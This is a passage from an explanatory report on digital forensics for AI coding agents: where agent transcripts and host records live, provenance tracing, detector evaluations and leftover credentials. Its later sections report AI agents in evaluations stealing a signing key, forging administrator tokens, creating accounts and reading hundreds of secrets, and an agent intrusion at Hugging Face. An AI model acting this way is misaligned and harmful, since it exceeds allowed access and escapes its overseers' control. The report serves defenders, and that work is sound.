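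Recorded reasoning can help with the classification, but OpenClaw can only save what the model's provider sends. Gruber and Hilgert note that the providers of leading models such as Claude and Gemini send summaries and encrypted data instead of the full reasoning. They found the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash informative, but they also cite research in which reasoning models often failed to mention the cues that had shaped their answers. So a summary that reads "the user wants hourly checks" supports the view that the agent was interpreting a request, but it doesn't rule out other influences.

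The transcript also contains more than the user saw. With some models, OpenClaw hides the reasoning and the details of tool calls and forwards only the final text. If a responder asks about a job that the agent created without mentioning it, the developer is likely to say they don't recognise it. They may be telling the truth, even though the job's creation is in the transcript.

### Five kinds of evidence, and a harder case

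Gruber and Hilgert sort what they found into five "planes":

- reasoning and cognition, or how the agent thought
- identity and configuration, or what it was and what it could do
- knowledge and recall, or what it knew
- communication, or who exchanged messages with it and what each side could see
- actions and effects, or what it did

A single file can belong to several planes. A transcript, for instance, contains reasoning, messages and actions. The taxonomy is mainly useful as a checklist, so that an investigator who finds the agent's commands also looks for the memory and settings that influenced them.

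To test whether the planes fit other systems, the researchers compared them with published lists of artifacts from ChatGPT's mobile app and from AutoGen, a Microsoft framework in which several agents exchange messages. Every AI-specific artifact on those lists fitted one of the planes. This is limited support, because the planes are broad and two of them, reasoning and action, were effectively empty in both comparisons. The ChatGPT app doesn't run tools on the phone, and the AutoGen study had recovered no reasoning and no structured record of actions. The evidence for these two planes, which matter most for judging leftovers, therefore comes from OpenClaw alone. Gruber and Hilgert call the check preliminary and say that other agents need hands-on study.

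*Forensic Analysis of Artifacts from Microsoft's Multi-Agent LLM Platform AutoGen* (Walker, Gharaibeh and colleagues, 2024) shows how little evidence an investigator may have when the software keeps no transcript. The researchers gave AutoGen three tasks on a Windows 10 virtual machine, which they reset before each one. The tasks were to write code that counts prime numbers, draft an email selling car insurance, and show how a C++ program might crash. One agent did the work, and another stood in for the user and judged the results. After three messages, the researchers stopped the program and saved the disk and memory. They had also recorded all network traffic.

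The disk showed that somebody had installed AutoGen, and when. The network traffic showed connections to OpenAI's servers, but encryption hid the contents. Depending on the task, memory sometimes held a reply from the model. Walker and colleagues could recover the user's opening prompt from the script that started the agents. They couldn't establish whether a person or an agent had written the later prompts, and they left that question to future work. Earlier versions of AutoGen had a logging function whose logs might have settled this, but the developers had deprecated it.

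The two studies differed largely because OpenClaw writes its conversations to disk and the tested version of AutoGen did not. Satter, Salmon and colleagues (2026), a team that includes two of the AutoGen researchers, built a tool called MCPRecon that can recover part of what is missing. It searches a copy of a machine's memory for messages in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard through which agents call outside tools. It matches each request to its response by their shared identifier and recovers the tool's name, the arguments and the outcome. The team tested MCPRecon on several real programs and found that it could reliably reconstruct the traces. But somebody has to copy the memory before the machine is switched off, and a responder called in a week later will seldom have such a copy.

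### Collecting records from coding agents

Most coding agents keep records closer to OpenClaw's transcripts than to the almost nonexistent records of AutoGen, but the quality varies. The security company Nebulock lists where several of them store data. Claude Code keeps a history of prompts and a full transcript of each session, whose entries can include the working folder, the code branch and the model's name. For Windsurf, Nebulock expects an investigator to find only limited traces of the prompts.

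These lists can be incomplete. Nebulock describes Cursor's history as cached data from which an investigator may recover only some prompts. *AI Query History and AI App Artifacts*, IRFlow's documentation for a collection tool that supports eight AI products, lists a folder of Cursor agent transcripts that Nebulock doesn't mention. According to IRFlow, Claude Code's command-line and desktop versions keep separate stores. If a responder finds no trace of a script in one store, the other may have a record of it.

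AgentDFIR is an open-source tool that collects and reads the files of twelve products, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenClaw. It copies the files unaltered and computes a digest of each one, a short value that changes if the contents change. It also logs the collection, and each log entry depends on the one before, so later edits show up. These measures protect the evidence only after it is collected. *Lab Notes* (2026) points out that Claude Code's transcripts have no such protection while they are on the developer's machine.

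AgentDFIR never treats the model's text as proof that something happened. It assigns each action one of six states:

| State | Basis |
|---|---|
| Requested | A person asked for the action |
| Reported | The model wrote that it happened |
| Observed | The transcript contains a matching tool call |
| Corroborated | Independent records from the machine or network confirm it |
| Contradicted | Records from the machine show that it did not happen |
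| Unknown | There is too little evidence |

The distinction is useful for leftovers because agents often end a task with a summary of what they cleaned up. If an agent writes that it removed the hourly job, the removal is only "reported" unless the transcript also contains the call that removed it, in which case it is "observed". Even then, the responder must still check the schedule to confirm that the job is gone.

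AgentDFIR can also attribute each line of an agent's instruction file to the session that wrote it, and indicate whether a person's prompt or a tool's output led to the change. That could help an investigator find instructions that an attacker inserted through a web page. The project page includes no tests of how accurate these attributions are, and only six people had starred the project on GitHub, so it has probably had little outside scrutiny. Investigators can still use its six states without installing it.

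Elastic's July 2026 case shows why the user's side of the conversation is worth collecting. On the Mac, shells running under Claude Code had logged in to a web application through a temporary public address, opened a tunnel to a service on the laptop, and installed launch agents to keep the tunnel alive. Elastic concluded from its monitoring data that this could be a developer administering a local dashboard remotely or something more serious. A transcript in which the developer asked for remote access to the dashboard would make the innocent explanation more likely, if the developer confirmed writing the request. The tunnel would still be a risk, because an outsider might be able to use it.

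### What access to the model adds

Even a complete set of the agent's files does not include the model. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) argue that what investigators can conclude depends first on what they can access. With white-box access, they have the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), its training data and the records of how its developer built it. With grey-box access, they have the prompts, logs and tool calls from where the model was used, but not the model. With black-box access, they have only the model's inputs and outputs.

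The paper follows an invented case in which an AI assistant at a financial firm steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider, which has white-box access, traces the behaviour to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm, which has grey-box access, shows that a suspicious document in the assistant's files doesn't reproduce the behaviour by itself, which supports a finding of medium confidence. A regulator with black-box access can show that the harmful pattern exists but can't tell whether the fault is in the model or its inputs. The case illustrates the argument but doesn't test it, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun say nobody has yet evaluated their framework on a collection of real investigations.

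The OpenClaw study is classed as grey-box, and most companies that use somebody else's model will have the same level of access. That access is often enough to decide what to do about a leftover. A company can establish from its own records that the agent created a job, what the job runs, and which request came before it. It can then disable the job without the model's weights.

Explaining why the agent created the job is harder. OpenClaw doesn't save the full text the model received before each step, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank that text among the evidence that disappears fastest. Weights and training data last much longer, but they usually stay with the provider. The company that first notices the harm therefore tends to lack both, as Hugging Face did in July 2026.

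A provider may also change the model between the incident and the investigation. Dehghantanha and Homayoun want what they call model version attestation, a verifiable, timestamped record that ties a behaviour to the exact model, settings and data that produced it. Without one, an investigator with only outside access who reruns a request may be testing a different model under the same name.

### Why a rerun or a missing entry proves little

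Rerunning the request is unreliable even when the model hasn't changed. Gruber and Hilgert fixed every condition they could control and still couldn't make OpenClaw behave identically each time. They explain that the model's choices are partly random, the text assembled for it differs slightly between runs, and outside services return different answers. Configuration files, credential stores and folder layouts stayed the same across their runs, but the reasoning, the choice of tools and the agent's own memory entries varied.

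The catalogue is therefore more useful for locating an artifact than for predicting whether a given request would produce it. A successful rerun shows that the agent could have created the job, but not that it did. Investigators who search only scheduled jobs can also miss recurring work that OpenClaw put in its file of periodic tasks.

Missing records are harder to interpret. Suppose the responder finds the hourly job but no tool call that created it. An intruder may have added the job directly. But the developer may have typed the command themselves, which OpenClaw allows, or the agent may have created the job in a session that has since expired. The call could also be in a subagent's transcript or in files left over from an upgrade. Somebody may also have edited the transcript, and the runtime logs can help check for this if they survive. Gruber and Hilgert treat a tool call that appears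 in the logs but not in the transcript as a possible sign of tampering.

When AgentDFIR finds a subagent with no verified parent, it reports unexpected activity and lists the evidence, but doesn't call it a compromise. This caution seems right for scheduled jobs as well. A missing entry is a reason to check the other places where a record could be, and it becomes evidence of an outsider only as investigators rule out the innocent explanations.

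An agent can also create artifacts that aren't named in its transcript. If it runs an installer, the transcript contains the command and whatever the installer printed, but the installer may silently add a background service or a scheduled job. Searching the transcript for the service's name would then find nothing, even though the agent's command caused it to be installed. To connect the service to the command, a responder needs the operating system's record of which process started which.

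## Scripts, scheduled jobs and processes: what the host records

An operating system keeps records of files, schedules and processes regardless of which program created them, so these records can fill gaps in an agent's transcript. But most machines record little detail unless an administrator has set up logging beforehand. On Linux, the audit system can log every program launch with its time, command line, user and parent process (the process that started it). Windows can also log process creation, and Microsoft's Sysmon tool adds network connections. Commercial security products like the one Huntress used collect much the same information. If none of these was active, investigators have only the files themselves, the scheduler's own logs and any processes still running.

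Even detailed records usually attribute activity to a user account, so the files and jobs that an agent creates while running as the developer appear under the developer's name. The parent process is often the only field that distinguishes the agent's commands from those the developer types, because only the agent's commands descend from the harness.

### Four kinds of leftover

Each kind of leftover corresponds to a technique in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. A match means only that intruders use the same mechanism.

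| Leftover | ATT&CK technique | What a restart removes |
|---|---|---|
| Script | Command and Scripting Interpreter (T1059), once something runs it | Nothing, unless the script is in a temporary folder that the system empties |
| Scheduled job | Scheduled Task/Job (T1053), including Cron (T1053.003) and Windows tasks (T1053.005) | Nothing |
| Service | Create or Modify System Process (T1543), including Linux services (T1543.002) and macOS launch agents (T1543.001) | Only services that somebody created for the current boot |
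| Background process | T1059, for the command that started it | The process, its memory and its connections |

A script file has an owner, a modification time and, on many systems, a creation time. The owner can change the modification time, so it is weak evidence on its own. An investigator can identify the program that wrote the script only from an audit record of the write, which exists only if somebody was monitoring the folder. A script runs only when something else starts it, and the file doesn't show whether that has happened. A log of program launches may show it, but the log often contains only the script's path and not its commands, which somebody may have edited since the launch. Reading the script shows which addresses it would contact, but not whether it has contacted them.

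For a scheduled job on Linux, the main record is the cron table, a file that lists one user's jobs. Each line gives the schedule and the command. The file has only one modification time, which changes whenever anyone edits any line. If the developer added a backup job in May and the agent added the import check in June, the file's date is June for both. The system log usually has an entry for each edit and each run, with the time, the account and, for runs, the command. It doesn't include the program that made the edit or the addresses that the job contacted. The system also deletes old logs, so if a job has run for months, the record of its creation may be gone. On Windows, a task's definition can name an author and a date, but the program that creates the task supplies both and can enter anything.

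A service's definition gives the command it runs, the account it runs under and the conditions that start it, such as a reboot, a login or a crash of the previous copy. On most Linux systems, the service manager logs each start and stop and keeps the program's output. Some machines hold this log only in memory, so a reboot erases it. By default, Windows logs the installation of a new service, including the path of the program the service runs.

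The host holds more detail about a background process than about the other three while the process is running, but the least after it ends. The operating system can list its parent, start time, command line, working folder, open files and current connections. All of this disappears when the process ends or the machine restarts, unless something recorded it. The listed parent may also be misleading, because if the original parent exits first, Linux assigns a new one, usually the first process on the system. A development server left over from yesterday's agent session can therefore look as if the machine started it.

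Network contacts are the hardest field to recover for all four. A list of open connections shows only current ones, and a firewall log identifies the machine but not the process, as Alibaba's team discovered. When an agent runs inside a container, a virtual machine or Windows' built-in Linux environment, its processes and connections aren't visible from the host, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which tests a detector for Windows computers.

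Checking only for scheduled jobs and services can also miss an attacker's main way in. Elastic's ATT&CK mapping of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face includes T1059 (Command and Scripting Interpreter) and the use of stolen accounts, but not T1053 (Scheduled Task/Job) or T1543 (Create or Modify System Process).

### Why ancestry stops at the scheduler

Process ancestry is the chain from a process to its parent, the parent's parent and so on. While an agent is active, this chain works well for identifying the programs it launched. In an example from Sysdig, a security company, a developer saw one response from a coding agent, while the operating system recorded 64 program launches in a tree several levels deep. Anyone with that tree could trace each launch back to the agent.

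When the agent adds the hourly import check, the command that edits the cron table descends from the harness. An hour later, cron starts the job, so the job's parent is cron and cron's parent is the first process on the system. Neither the agent nor the developer appears in the job's ancestry, and an intruder's job would have the same ancestry. Windows' task scheduler and the macOS program that starts launch agents cause the same problem.

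The record of the job's creation is therefore much more useful than the record of any later run. Elastic's detection rule "Persistence via GenAI Tool" produced one of the alerts that led its analysts to the launch agents on the developer's Mac. Such a rule can work because the AI tool is still in the process ancestry when the persistence is created. If nobody recorded the job's creation, investigators need another way to connect the job to whoever made it, and the cron table can provide one.

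### From events to a graph

In 2003, Samuel King and Peter Chen of the University of Michigan built BackTracker, a tool that connects events through files as well as through parent processes. It uses a modified Linux kernel to log the operations by which one object can affect another. Each operation becomes an edge in a provenance graph, pointing from cause to effect. The edge runs from parent to child when one process starts another, from process to file when a process writes a file, and from file to process when a process reads one.

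Here is a simplified log for the hourly import check:

| Time | Event | Edge |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | The harness starts a shell | harness → shell |
| 14:03 | The shell writes the script | shell → script |
| 14:05 | The shell adds the job to the cron table | shell → cron table |
| 14:06 | Cron reads the table | cron table → cron |
| 15:00 | Cron starts the job | cron → job |
| 15:00 | The job reads the script | script → job |
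| 15:01 | The job writes a results file | job → results file |
| 15:30 | The developer edits the script | editor → script |

Suppose a responder finds the results file and wants to know where it came from. The trace starts at the file and reads the log from the latest event to the earliest, keeping only events that could have affected something already in the graph:

1. The edit at 15:30 came after the job had written the file, so the trace ignores it.
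2. The job wrote the file at 15:01, so the job joins the graph.
3. The job had read the script and cron had started the job, so the script and cron join too.
4. Cron had read the table at 14:06, so the table joins.
5. The shell had written both the table and the script, and the harness had started the shell.

The trace has reached the agent even though the agent isn't among the job's ancestors. The times help remove false links. A trace from the 16:00 run would include the developer's edit, because the job would have read the edited script by then.

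A forward trace follows the same log in the other direction and collects everything that an object could have affected. Starting from the shell, it finds the script, the cron table, the job and the results file. Investigators can use a backward trace to help establish an artifact's origin, and a forward trace to see what the artifact has done so far and what else the same session left behind.

*Enriching intrusion alerts through multi-host causality* (King, Mao and colleagues, 2005) describes a case much like the import check. An intruder logs in with administrator rights and schedules a job to scan slowly for other vulnerable machines that night. Neither the login nor the scan is unusual enough to trigger an alert, but a graph connects them through the cron table.

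They also extended the method to several machines by matching each network message that one machine sent to its receipt on another. To test this, they released a worm among four web servers, with ordinary web traffic in the background, and logged more than 1.6 million events in 20 minutes. Starting from a suspicious process on one server, they traced the worm back to the server it infected first, and from there forward to the other two.

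The graph can link activity across machines only if the organisation itself logs them, and it loses the connection when information leaves those systems. If an intruder copies a password and logs in with it a week later, no recorded event connects the theft to the login. The same applies to tokens that an agent leaves behind.

### Dependency explosion

An edge in the graph means only that one thing could have affected another. Long-running processes make this a serious problem. Cron, for example, reads every user's table and starts every user's jobs. Suppose an intruder adds a job to a different user's table at 14:20 and cron reads it a minute later. At 15:00 cron starts the import check, so a backward trace from the harmless results file includes the intruder's session.

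In dependency explosion, everything a process produces seems to depend on everything it has read. *NODOZE* (Hassan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) explains that this happens because most tools treat a process's whole life as one node in a graph. In its example, a web browser downloaded both malware and a harmless diagnostic tool, and an analyst couldn't tell from the graph which website had supplied which file. Such graphs can contain thousands or even millions of nodes.

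An agent's harness poses much the same problem as the browser. It may run for hours, reading web pages, files and messages and starting commands in between. A graph built only from the host's records would connect the scheduled job to every page the agent had read before creating it. If one of those pages contained planted instructions, the graph wouldn't distinguish it from the others. The agent's transcript can narrow down the pages if investigators can match it to the host's events.

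Researchers have tried to limit the explosion of dependencies by dividing a long-running process into separate units of work. Hassan and colleagues object that this requires either changing the programs or doing training runs with typical workloads, which is often impractical in a company. BackTracker instead leaves out known sources of noise, such as a file that the Linux login program reads and writes at every login, which makes each login seem to depend on all the earlier ones. King and colleagues acknowledge that filtering can hide important events. For example, leaving out the cron table would remove both the false link to the intruder and the true link to the agent.

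Many companies have only the records of a commercial security product, and graphs built from those can be even less precise. Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026) built a graph from such records in *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*. The product had logged when a program began to access data, but not each read and write or when the access ended, so the graph includes some dependencies that may never have existed.

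### NoDoze and the value of rarity

Hassan and colleagues built NoDoze to sort alerts from another security product. They assumed that a real attack would have something unusual in its history or effects, even if the event that set off the alert looked ordinary.

In the paper's main example, two alerts concern programs that made unusual connections to other machines. One program was ransomware that an employee had downloaded from a website, and it went on to encrypt files. The other was a diagnostic script that technical support had run, and it was followed by common commands for reading its output. Although the alerts looked alike, the chains of events around them were different.

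NoDoze first estimates how normal each event in a chain is:

probability = times this exact event has happened ÷ times the same program has done the same kind of thing to any target

If the backup script accounts for 50 of cron's 1,000 recorded program starts, its probability is 0.05. NoDoze multiplies these probabilities along the chain, with weights for the kinds of objects involved and a correction for the chain's length, then subtracts the product from 1 to get an anomaly score. It counts an event at most once a day on each machine, to make it harder for an intruder to make something look normal by repeating it.

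The researchers tested NoDoze on 191 machines at NEC Labs America, a corporate research laboratory. Over five days, the machines produced about a billion events and the existing security product raised 364 alerts. Fifty came from attacks the researchers had staged, and the other 314 were false alarms. With the threshold set low enough to keep all 50 real alerts, NoDoze removed 84% of the false ones. It also shrank the graphs for ten of the attacks about a hundredfold. One graph went from 5,948 nodes to 19.

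These results are encouraging but probably overstate how well the method works. The researchers measured the 84% on the same alerts they had used to choose the threshold, and they had staged all the attacks themselves. They also assumed that nobody had tampered with the logs, and they excluded intruders who imitate normal activity. NoDoze can't help when nothing has raised an alert, which may be the case for a forgotten job that somebody finds by chance.

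Agents would cause a further difficulty, because an agent that writes a script under a new name and schedules it creates events that have never happened before. The formula gives such an event a probability of zero, which makes the whole product zero and the anomaly score 1, the maximum. The harmless import check and an intruder's new job could therefore both get the highest score. A company could count broader events instead, such as "the agent scheduled a script", but then a malicious script scheduled through the agent would look normal too.

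Speed is a limitation for anyone who wants to trace every alert. NoDoze handled 95% of its alerts in under 200 seconds each, but customers of security products may face tens of millions of alerts a day, according to Oliver, Batta and colleagues (2024) in *Carbon Filter*. Speed matters less after an incident, when a team may have a few dozen leftovers to trace and can wait three minutes for each. Interpreting the results is a bigger problem. *Know the Normal, Track the Attack* (2026) cites an industry survey in which the effort this takes was a key obstacle to using provenance-based products. Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues (2026), in *Rising From the Ashes*, also list human effort among the obstacles to forensic provenance analysis, and suggest that AI agents could take on some of this kind of work.

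### What newer evaluations found

Since NoDoze, researchers have mostly trained models on graphs of normal activity to flag whatever deviates from it. They reported nearly perfect results for many of these detectors, but evaluations from 2025 and 2026 give good reasons to doubt that the results would carry over to real investigations.

Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, examined the code of nine detectors. One of them, ThreaTrace, had a reported precision (the share of alarms that are correct) of 0.938, but only seven of its 994 alarms concerned something that its own list labelled as part of the attack. The reported figure was high because the scoring rule counted an alarm as correct if it concerned anything within two steps of a labelled object. That may be enough to tell an analyst roughly where to look, but it is no use for deciding whether to delete a particular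 script, because a harmless script can easily be two steps from a malicious one.

Moon and colleagues also found four detectors whose developers had used the answers in the test data to choose a model or a threshold. When Moon's team removed this advantage from two of the designs, the scores fell by 0.16 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Simple methods have also done well. Guerra and colleagues describe a 2025 evaluation by Bilot and colleagues in which a lightweight detector matched or beat more complex ones on many datasets. Guerra and colleagues also tested a simple list of the program names and file paths seen in training, flagging everything else. On four datasets, this list matched or beat their selection of existing trained detectors on key measures. Their own more elaborate model had a clear advantage only on the dataset with the most detailed records.

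If these detectors mostly flag unfamiliar names, they are poorly suited to agent leftovers. The import check would stand out because its name is new. The miner on the Linux machine that Huntress investigated had the name of a standard login service, so a detector that checked only names could have missed it.

The test data is another weakness. Most evaluations use recordings of exercises run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, and published in 2018 and 2020, before coding agents existed. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) reviews the main datasets and finds that none includes matched pairs of harmless and malicious sessions or any information about AI agents. Accuracy on these datasets therefore doesn't measure how well a detector can tell an agent's job from an intruder's.

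*How Far Should We Need to Go* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to real conditions by testing five detectors on data from customers of two commercial security services. One test used a mining attack that had affected more than 2,000 cloud machines and used cron to keep running. The researchers trained each detector on four days of logs from before the attack. Four of the five did little better than chance, or worse, at ranking malicious items above harmless ones. The exception, NodLink, found 86% of the malicious processes because their encoded command lines were so unusual, but it also raised 39,830 false alarms.

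The number of correct alarms was misleading too. NodLink flagged 27,329 malicious processes in one run, but they came from only 112 distinct programs, because a program creates a new process each time it starts. A single hourly job would add 168 processes to the graph in a week, and someone reviewing leftovers would want them grouped into one entry.

### Comparing leftovers with normal automation

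Hostile automation can look ordinary, which limits the common suggestion of recording what an organisation's automation normally does and comparing anything suspicious with that baseline. SANS recommended such a baseline after the Hugging Face break-in so that "hostile automation stands apart from it", but also said that the agents' early probing had blended into the legitimate automation already running there. A better baseline might have helped.

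A baseline works best when normal activity is stable, and Xiao and colleagues show how quickly it fails otherwise. They trained the five detectors on one day of a Windows machine whose activity kept changing, then ran them for the following week. Three detectors flagged more than 23% of harmless items. Another, Orthrus, flagged less than 1%, but it had caught only nine of more than 31,000 malicious items in the mining attack, so a lack of alerts from it was weak evidence that a machine was clean. When they trained detectors on one machine and tested them on another, average performance fell by about 27%.

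The length of the baseline also matters. Many detectors set their alarm threshold at the highest score seen during normal activity. Moon and colleagues point out that if the baseline contains N harmless items, the chance that a new harmless item scores higher than all of them is 1/(N + 1), provided the new items come from the same mix as the old ones. A baseline of 99 items would therefore give false alarms on about 1% of new harmless items. In one test, using only part of a day's normal activity to set the threshold raised the median number of false alarms from 2 to 464. Agents make false alarms more likely because their new work often doesn't come from the same mix. Their methods can vary even when the request doesn't, as OpenClaw's did, and a change of model or task could abruptly change how an agent works.

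Agents' normal activity also overlaps with that of intruders. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* examined how coding agents set off rules the company wrote to catch human attackers. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the data covered seven days in June 2026. The agents decrypted passwords saved in browsers, listed the contents of Windows' credential store, downloaded files with built-in system tools and wrote to the startup folder, whose contents run at every login. In *FP*, a post on the security company Rapid7's forum, a user reports that Claude Code triggered a high-priority rule just by searching for installed versions of Python.

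A company could silence the alerts by adding all of this to its baseline, but that would also silence them for an intruder working through the agent. Google Cloud warns that opening a project or running its usual setup command can execute an attacker's code that looks like legitimate project automation. *Detecting Shadow AI* concludes that behaviour alone can't distinguish agents from ordinary software on a developer's computer. If so, behaviour alone is unlikely to distinguish a harmless agent from a hijacked one, which is harder.

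A baseline may even include the intruder's activity. In another of Xiao and colleagues' real cases, the attacker was on the machine before monitoring began, so the training data included the attack. NodLink still flagged most of the malicious processes because they remained rare, but a job that had run every hour for months wouldn't be rare. The researchers' method for reducing false alarms has a similar weakness. It groups similar processes and treats frequent ones as probably harmless, which could include an intruder's hourly job. The method cut the number of items to review by about two-thirds.

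A baseline, or list of each machine's jobs and services from before an incident, is more useful for finding new entries than for judging them. Responders can set aside the entries that haven't changed, at least when they have reason to think the list predates the break-in, but they still have to trace the rest.

Elastic advises companies to keep alerts for a few important outcomes, including access to credentials and new persistence, even when the program responsible is an approved agent. They can then reduce the noise from routine actions such as installing packages. This avoids trusting everything an agent does, and it records the creation of a job while the agent is still in the job's ancestry. Sophos found agents writing to the startup folder during ordinary work, however, so the alerts won't be rare.

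## Temporary credentials and accounts that outlive the task

A leftover credential can restore access even when no program is running on the target. The database token that the agent requested for the import check doesn't run as a process or appear in a schedule, and may exist only as a line in a settings file. Anyone with a copy may be able to use it from another computer. A responder could therefore trace every script, job and service on the developer's machine, remove the malicious ones, and still leave an intruder with a way in.

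The service that accepts the credential, such as the database or the cloud provider, usually has the most useful records. They can show when the service issued the token, to which identity, and when it was last used. An account can provide longer-lasting access than a token, because whoever controls the account can often set a new password or create more keys.

### Lifetimes and revocation

An API key is a secret string that a program sends instead of a password. A short-lived cloud token does the same job but expires after minutes or hours. Programs use a refresh token to get new short-lived tokens without making the user log in again. A login service uses a signing key to sign tokens. The key itself isn't sent to other services, but they trust any token with a valid signature.

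| Credential | Usual lifetime | How to cancel it | Records it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | Until somebody changes it | Change it, and end open sessions separately | Logins, usually with time and network address |
| API key | Often no expiry date | Disable it at the service that issued it | Its creation, and sometimes each use |
| Short-lived cloud token | Minutes to hours | Wait, or block the identity behind it | The request for the token, and often its uses |
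| Refresh token | Days to months, sometimes longer | Revoke it at the login service | Each exchange for a new token |
| Signing key | Until administrators replace it, often years | Replace it, and make every service stop trusting the old one | Possibly none when somebody signs with a stolen copy |

Changing a password may or may not cancel existing tokens, depending on the provider and its settings. Two-factor login usually doesn't stop someone with a stolen token, because the owner has already completed the login.

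Many short-lived tokens are signed statements that name a user, list the user's rights and give an expiry time. A service that receives one checks the signature and expiry time, often without contacting the login service. This is fast, but the service may keep accepting a revoked token unless it also checks a list of revoked tokens.

Replacing one token achieves little if the signing key is exposed. Anyone with the key can sign a new token for whatever user and rights they choose. Short lifetimes don't help, because they can sign another when the first expires. Administrators have to replace the key, which also invalidates every legitimate token signed with it and may interrupt a lot of work.

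### Deleting a key doesn't cancel it

Deleting a file that holds an API key removes only that copy, and the service still accepts the key from any other. Agents tend to create extra copies. If an agent displays a settings file while debugging, for example, the key may end up in the transcript. Backups and repository history may also contain it. Deleting the file first can make the key harder to revoke, because the responder may lose the only record of which key it was. Once the service has revoked the key, the remaining copies give no access and can be kept as evidence.

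Exposed secrets often keep working for years. The Hacker News' *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don’t Know What Will Break* (2026) reports that 64% of the valid secrets discovered in 2022 by GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding exposed secrets, still worked in January 2026. As the article's title suggests, people hesitate to cancel a key when they don't know which programs depend on it. GitGuardian also found that sorting secrets only by whether they are valid misses 46% of the critical ones, probably in part because outsiders can't test every secret, such as the password to an internal database.

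Responders also need to cancel credentials that can create other credentials before the rest, or cancel everything at once. pipebreach reconstructs a break-in at Aqua Security, which makes the security scanner Trivy. Aqua replaced its credentials over several days, and during that time the attackers used a still-valid service account to generate replacement tokens.

### The leftover key of 19 July 2026

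On 13 July, a week after OpenAI had rebuilt its Artifactory package server, agents ran code on the server and stole its token-signing key. They forged an administrator token, and half an hour later they were using it to list the server's users, groups and permissions.

On 19 July, agents in a separate evaluation run found signing-key material, the means to decrypt it, and code for forging tokens. Earlier agents had left all of it in parts of Artifactory's cache that anyone who could reach the server could read without logging in. The later agents, running on a different internal model, decrypted the key and made a new administrator token, which Artifactory accepted. OpenAI writes that the agents "did not need to maintain a persistent implant in the target" because they could produce new credentials whenever they wanted.

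Besides the damage to the package server, agents in the same run gained administrator rights over a cluster of machines in OpenAI's cloud. Agents also read 956 secrets that day from the service where OpenAI stored credentials, including some belonging to its security monitoring tool.

An alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the evaluations at 17:37. In between, an agent created an administrator account on Artifactory. Responders deleted the account early the next morning, but that alone would not have ended the agents' access, since anyone with the key could have forged another token and created another account. OpenAI also cut off research workloads' access to Artifactory on 20 July and later removed the server from that environment.

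OpenAI appears to have learned of the 13 July theft only while investigating the 19 July alert. If so, it had no particular reason to replace the key before then. The account of 19 July comes from OpenAI alone, because the independent investigation by Wijk and colleagues covers only 26 June to 13 July.

This is strong evidence against assuming that inactive leftovers are harmless. Nothing in the leftover material was running, so a search for unfamiliar processes, scheduled jobs and services would have missed it. Someone who found only the encrypted key might also have thought it useless. The key was dangerous because the server still accepted it and later agents could read everything they needed to use it. OpenAI doesn't say whether the earlier agents meant others to find the material, but the risk was the same either way.

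Some inactive credentials are harmless. Two of the Hugging Face credentials that OpenAI found in the agents' outside storage account no longer worked because Hugging Face had already replaced them. The saved files would not have shown this, so OpenAI learned it only by asking.

### How an agent got a credential

Investigators can often trace a credential's origin by comparing the service's record of issuing it, the record of each use, and the agent's transcript. If the agent requested a database token for its task, the transcript should contain the request, and the database should have a record of issuing the token at the time of the session.

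A credential that an agent found will usually be older than the session or belong to somebody else. The transcript may show the agent opening the file that contained it. At Hugging Face, according to the identity-security company AuthMind, the intruding agent read a fixed database password on the first day and logged in with it later. The database's log alone would show a successful login with the correct password. An agent can also guess a password, in which case there may be no file to find, but the login may follow failed attempts. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* notes that Claude models got into three organisations' systems during misconfigured tests with techniques as basic as exploiting weak passwords.

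If the agent created an account or key, the service should have a record of its creation under the identity the agent was using. That record leads back to an earlier credential, and the investigator then has to find out how the agent got that one.

Misuse of the agent's credential by somebody else is harder to detect, because the service records the same identity whoever uses it. The clearest sign is activity that matches no tool call in the transcript, especially if it comes from a network where the agent never ran. But the import script the agent left behind also contacts the database every hour without a tool call, so an investigator has to account for such leftovers before suspecting an outsider.

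*The Credential That Should Have Expired* (Synergetic Solutions, 2026), a discussion exercise for incident responders, describes an invented company whose support agent, Harbor, starts reading and changing the records of customers that its current ticket doesn't mention. Company policy is that credentials expire after 90 days, but nobody added Harbor's to the list. The cause might be a fault in Harbor, an outsider with its key, or a customer who planted instructions in a ticket. All three would appear under Harbor's name in the identity log. If Harbor's transcripts contain matching tool calls, an outsider using a copied key becomes less likely, but somebody still has to read the tickets to distinguish a fault from planted instructions.

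OpenAI's incident included most of these cases within about three weeks. The last column of the table is an inference about what complete logs should contain, because OpenAI hasn't published the logs.

| Credential | How the agents got it | What a complete log should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Shared Artifactory login | OpenAI gave it to them for downloading packages | Normal logins that don't identify a particular agent |
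| Administrator token, 26 June | A flaw made the server issue it | A renewed token with more rights than the original login |
| Two administrator accounts, 26 June | They created them with that token | Two account creations, 13 and 22 minutes after the flaw was first used |
| Login for an outside storage account, 9 July | They found it in a public archive of pasted text | A valid login from an unfamiliar network |
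| Administrator token, 13 July | They forged it with the stolen signing key | Use of a token that the server has no record of issuing |

A token with no issue record is good evidence of forgery only if the service logs every token it issues and still has the log. Network addresses can also mislead. An agent in the cloud may use many addresses, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face joined its private network with a stolen key, which could make their traffic look internal. Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* recommends tying each token to the place where it should be used, so that a validly signed token from anywhere else raises an alert. This would catch a token copied to another machine more reliably than one that an intruder uses on the agent's own machine.

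Decoy credentials provide clearer evidence. Defenders leave a fake key where an intruder might look, and any attempt to use it raises an alert. SANS recommends them partly because agents can't easily tell decoys from working credentials. But a harmless agent might also try one while looking for a way to finish its task. The alert would then prove that the agent tried to use a credential nobody gave it, but not that an intruder was directing it.

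### Stolen or created at Hugging Face

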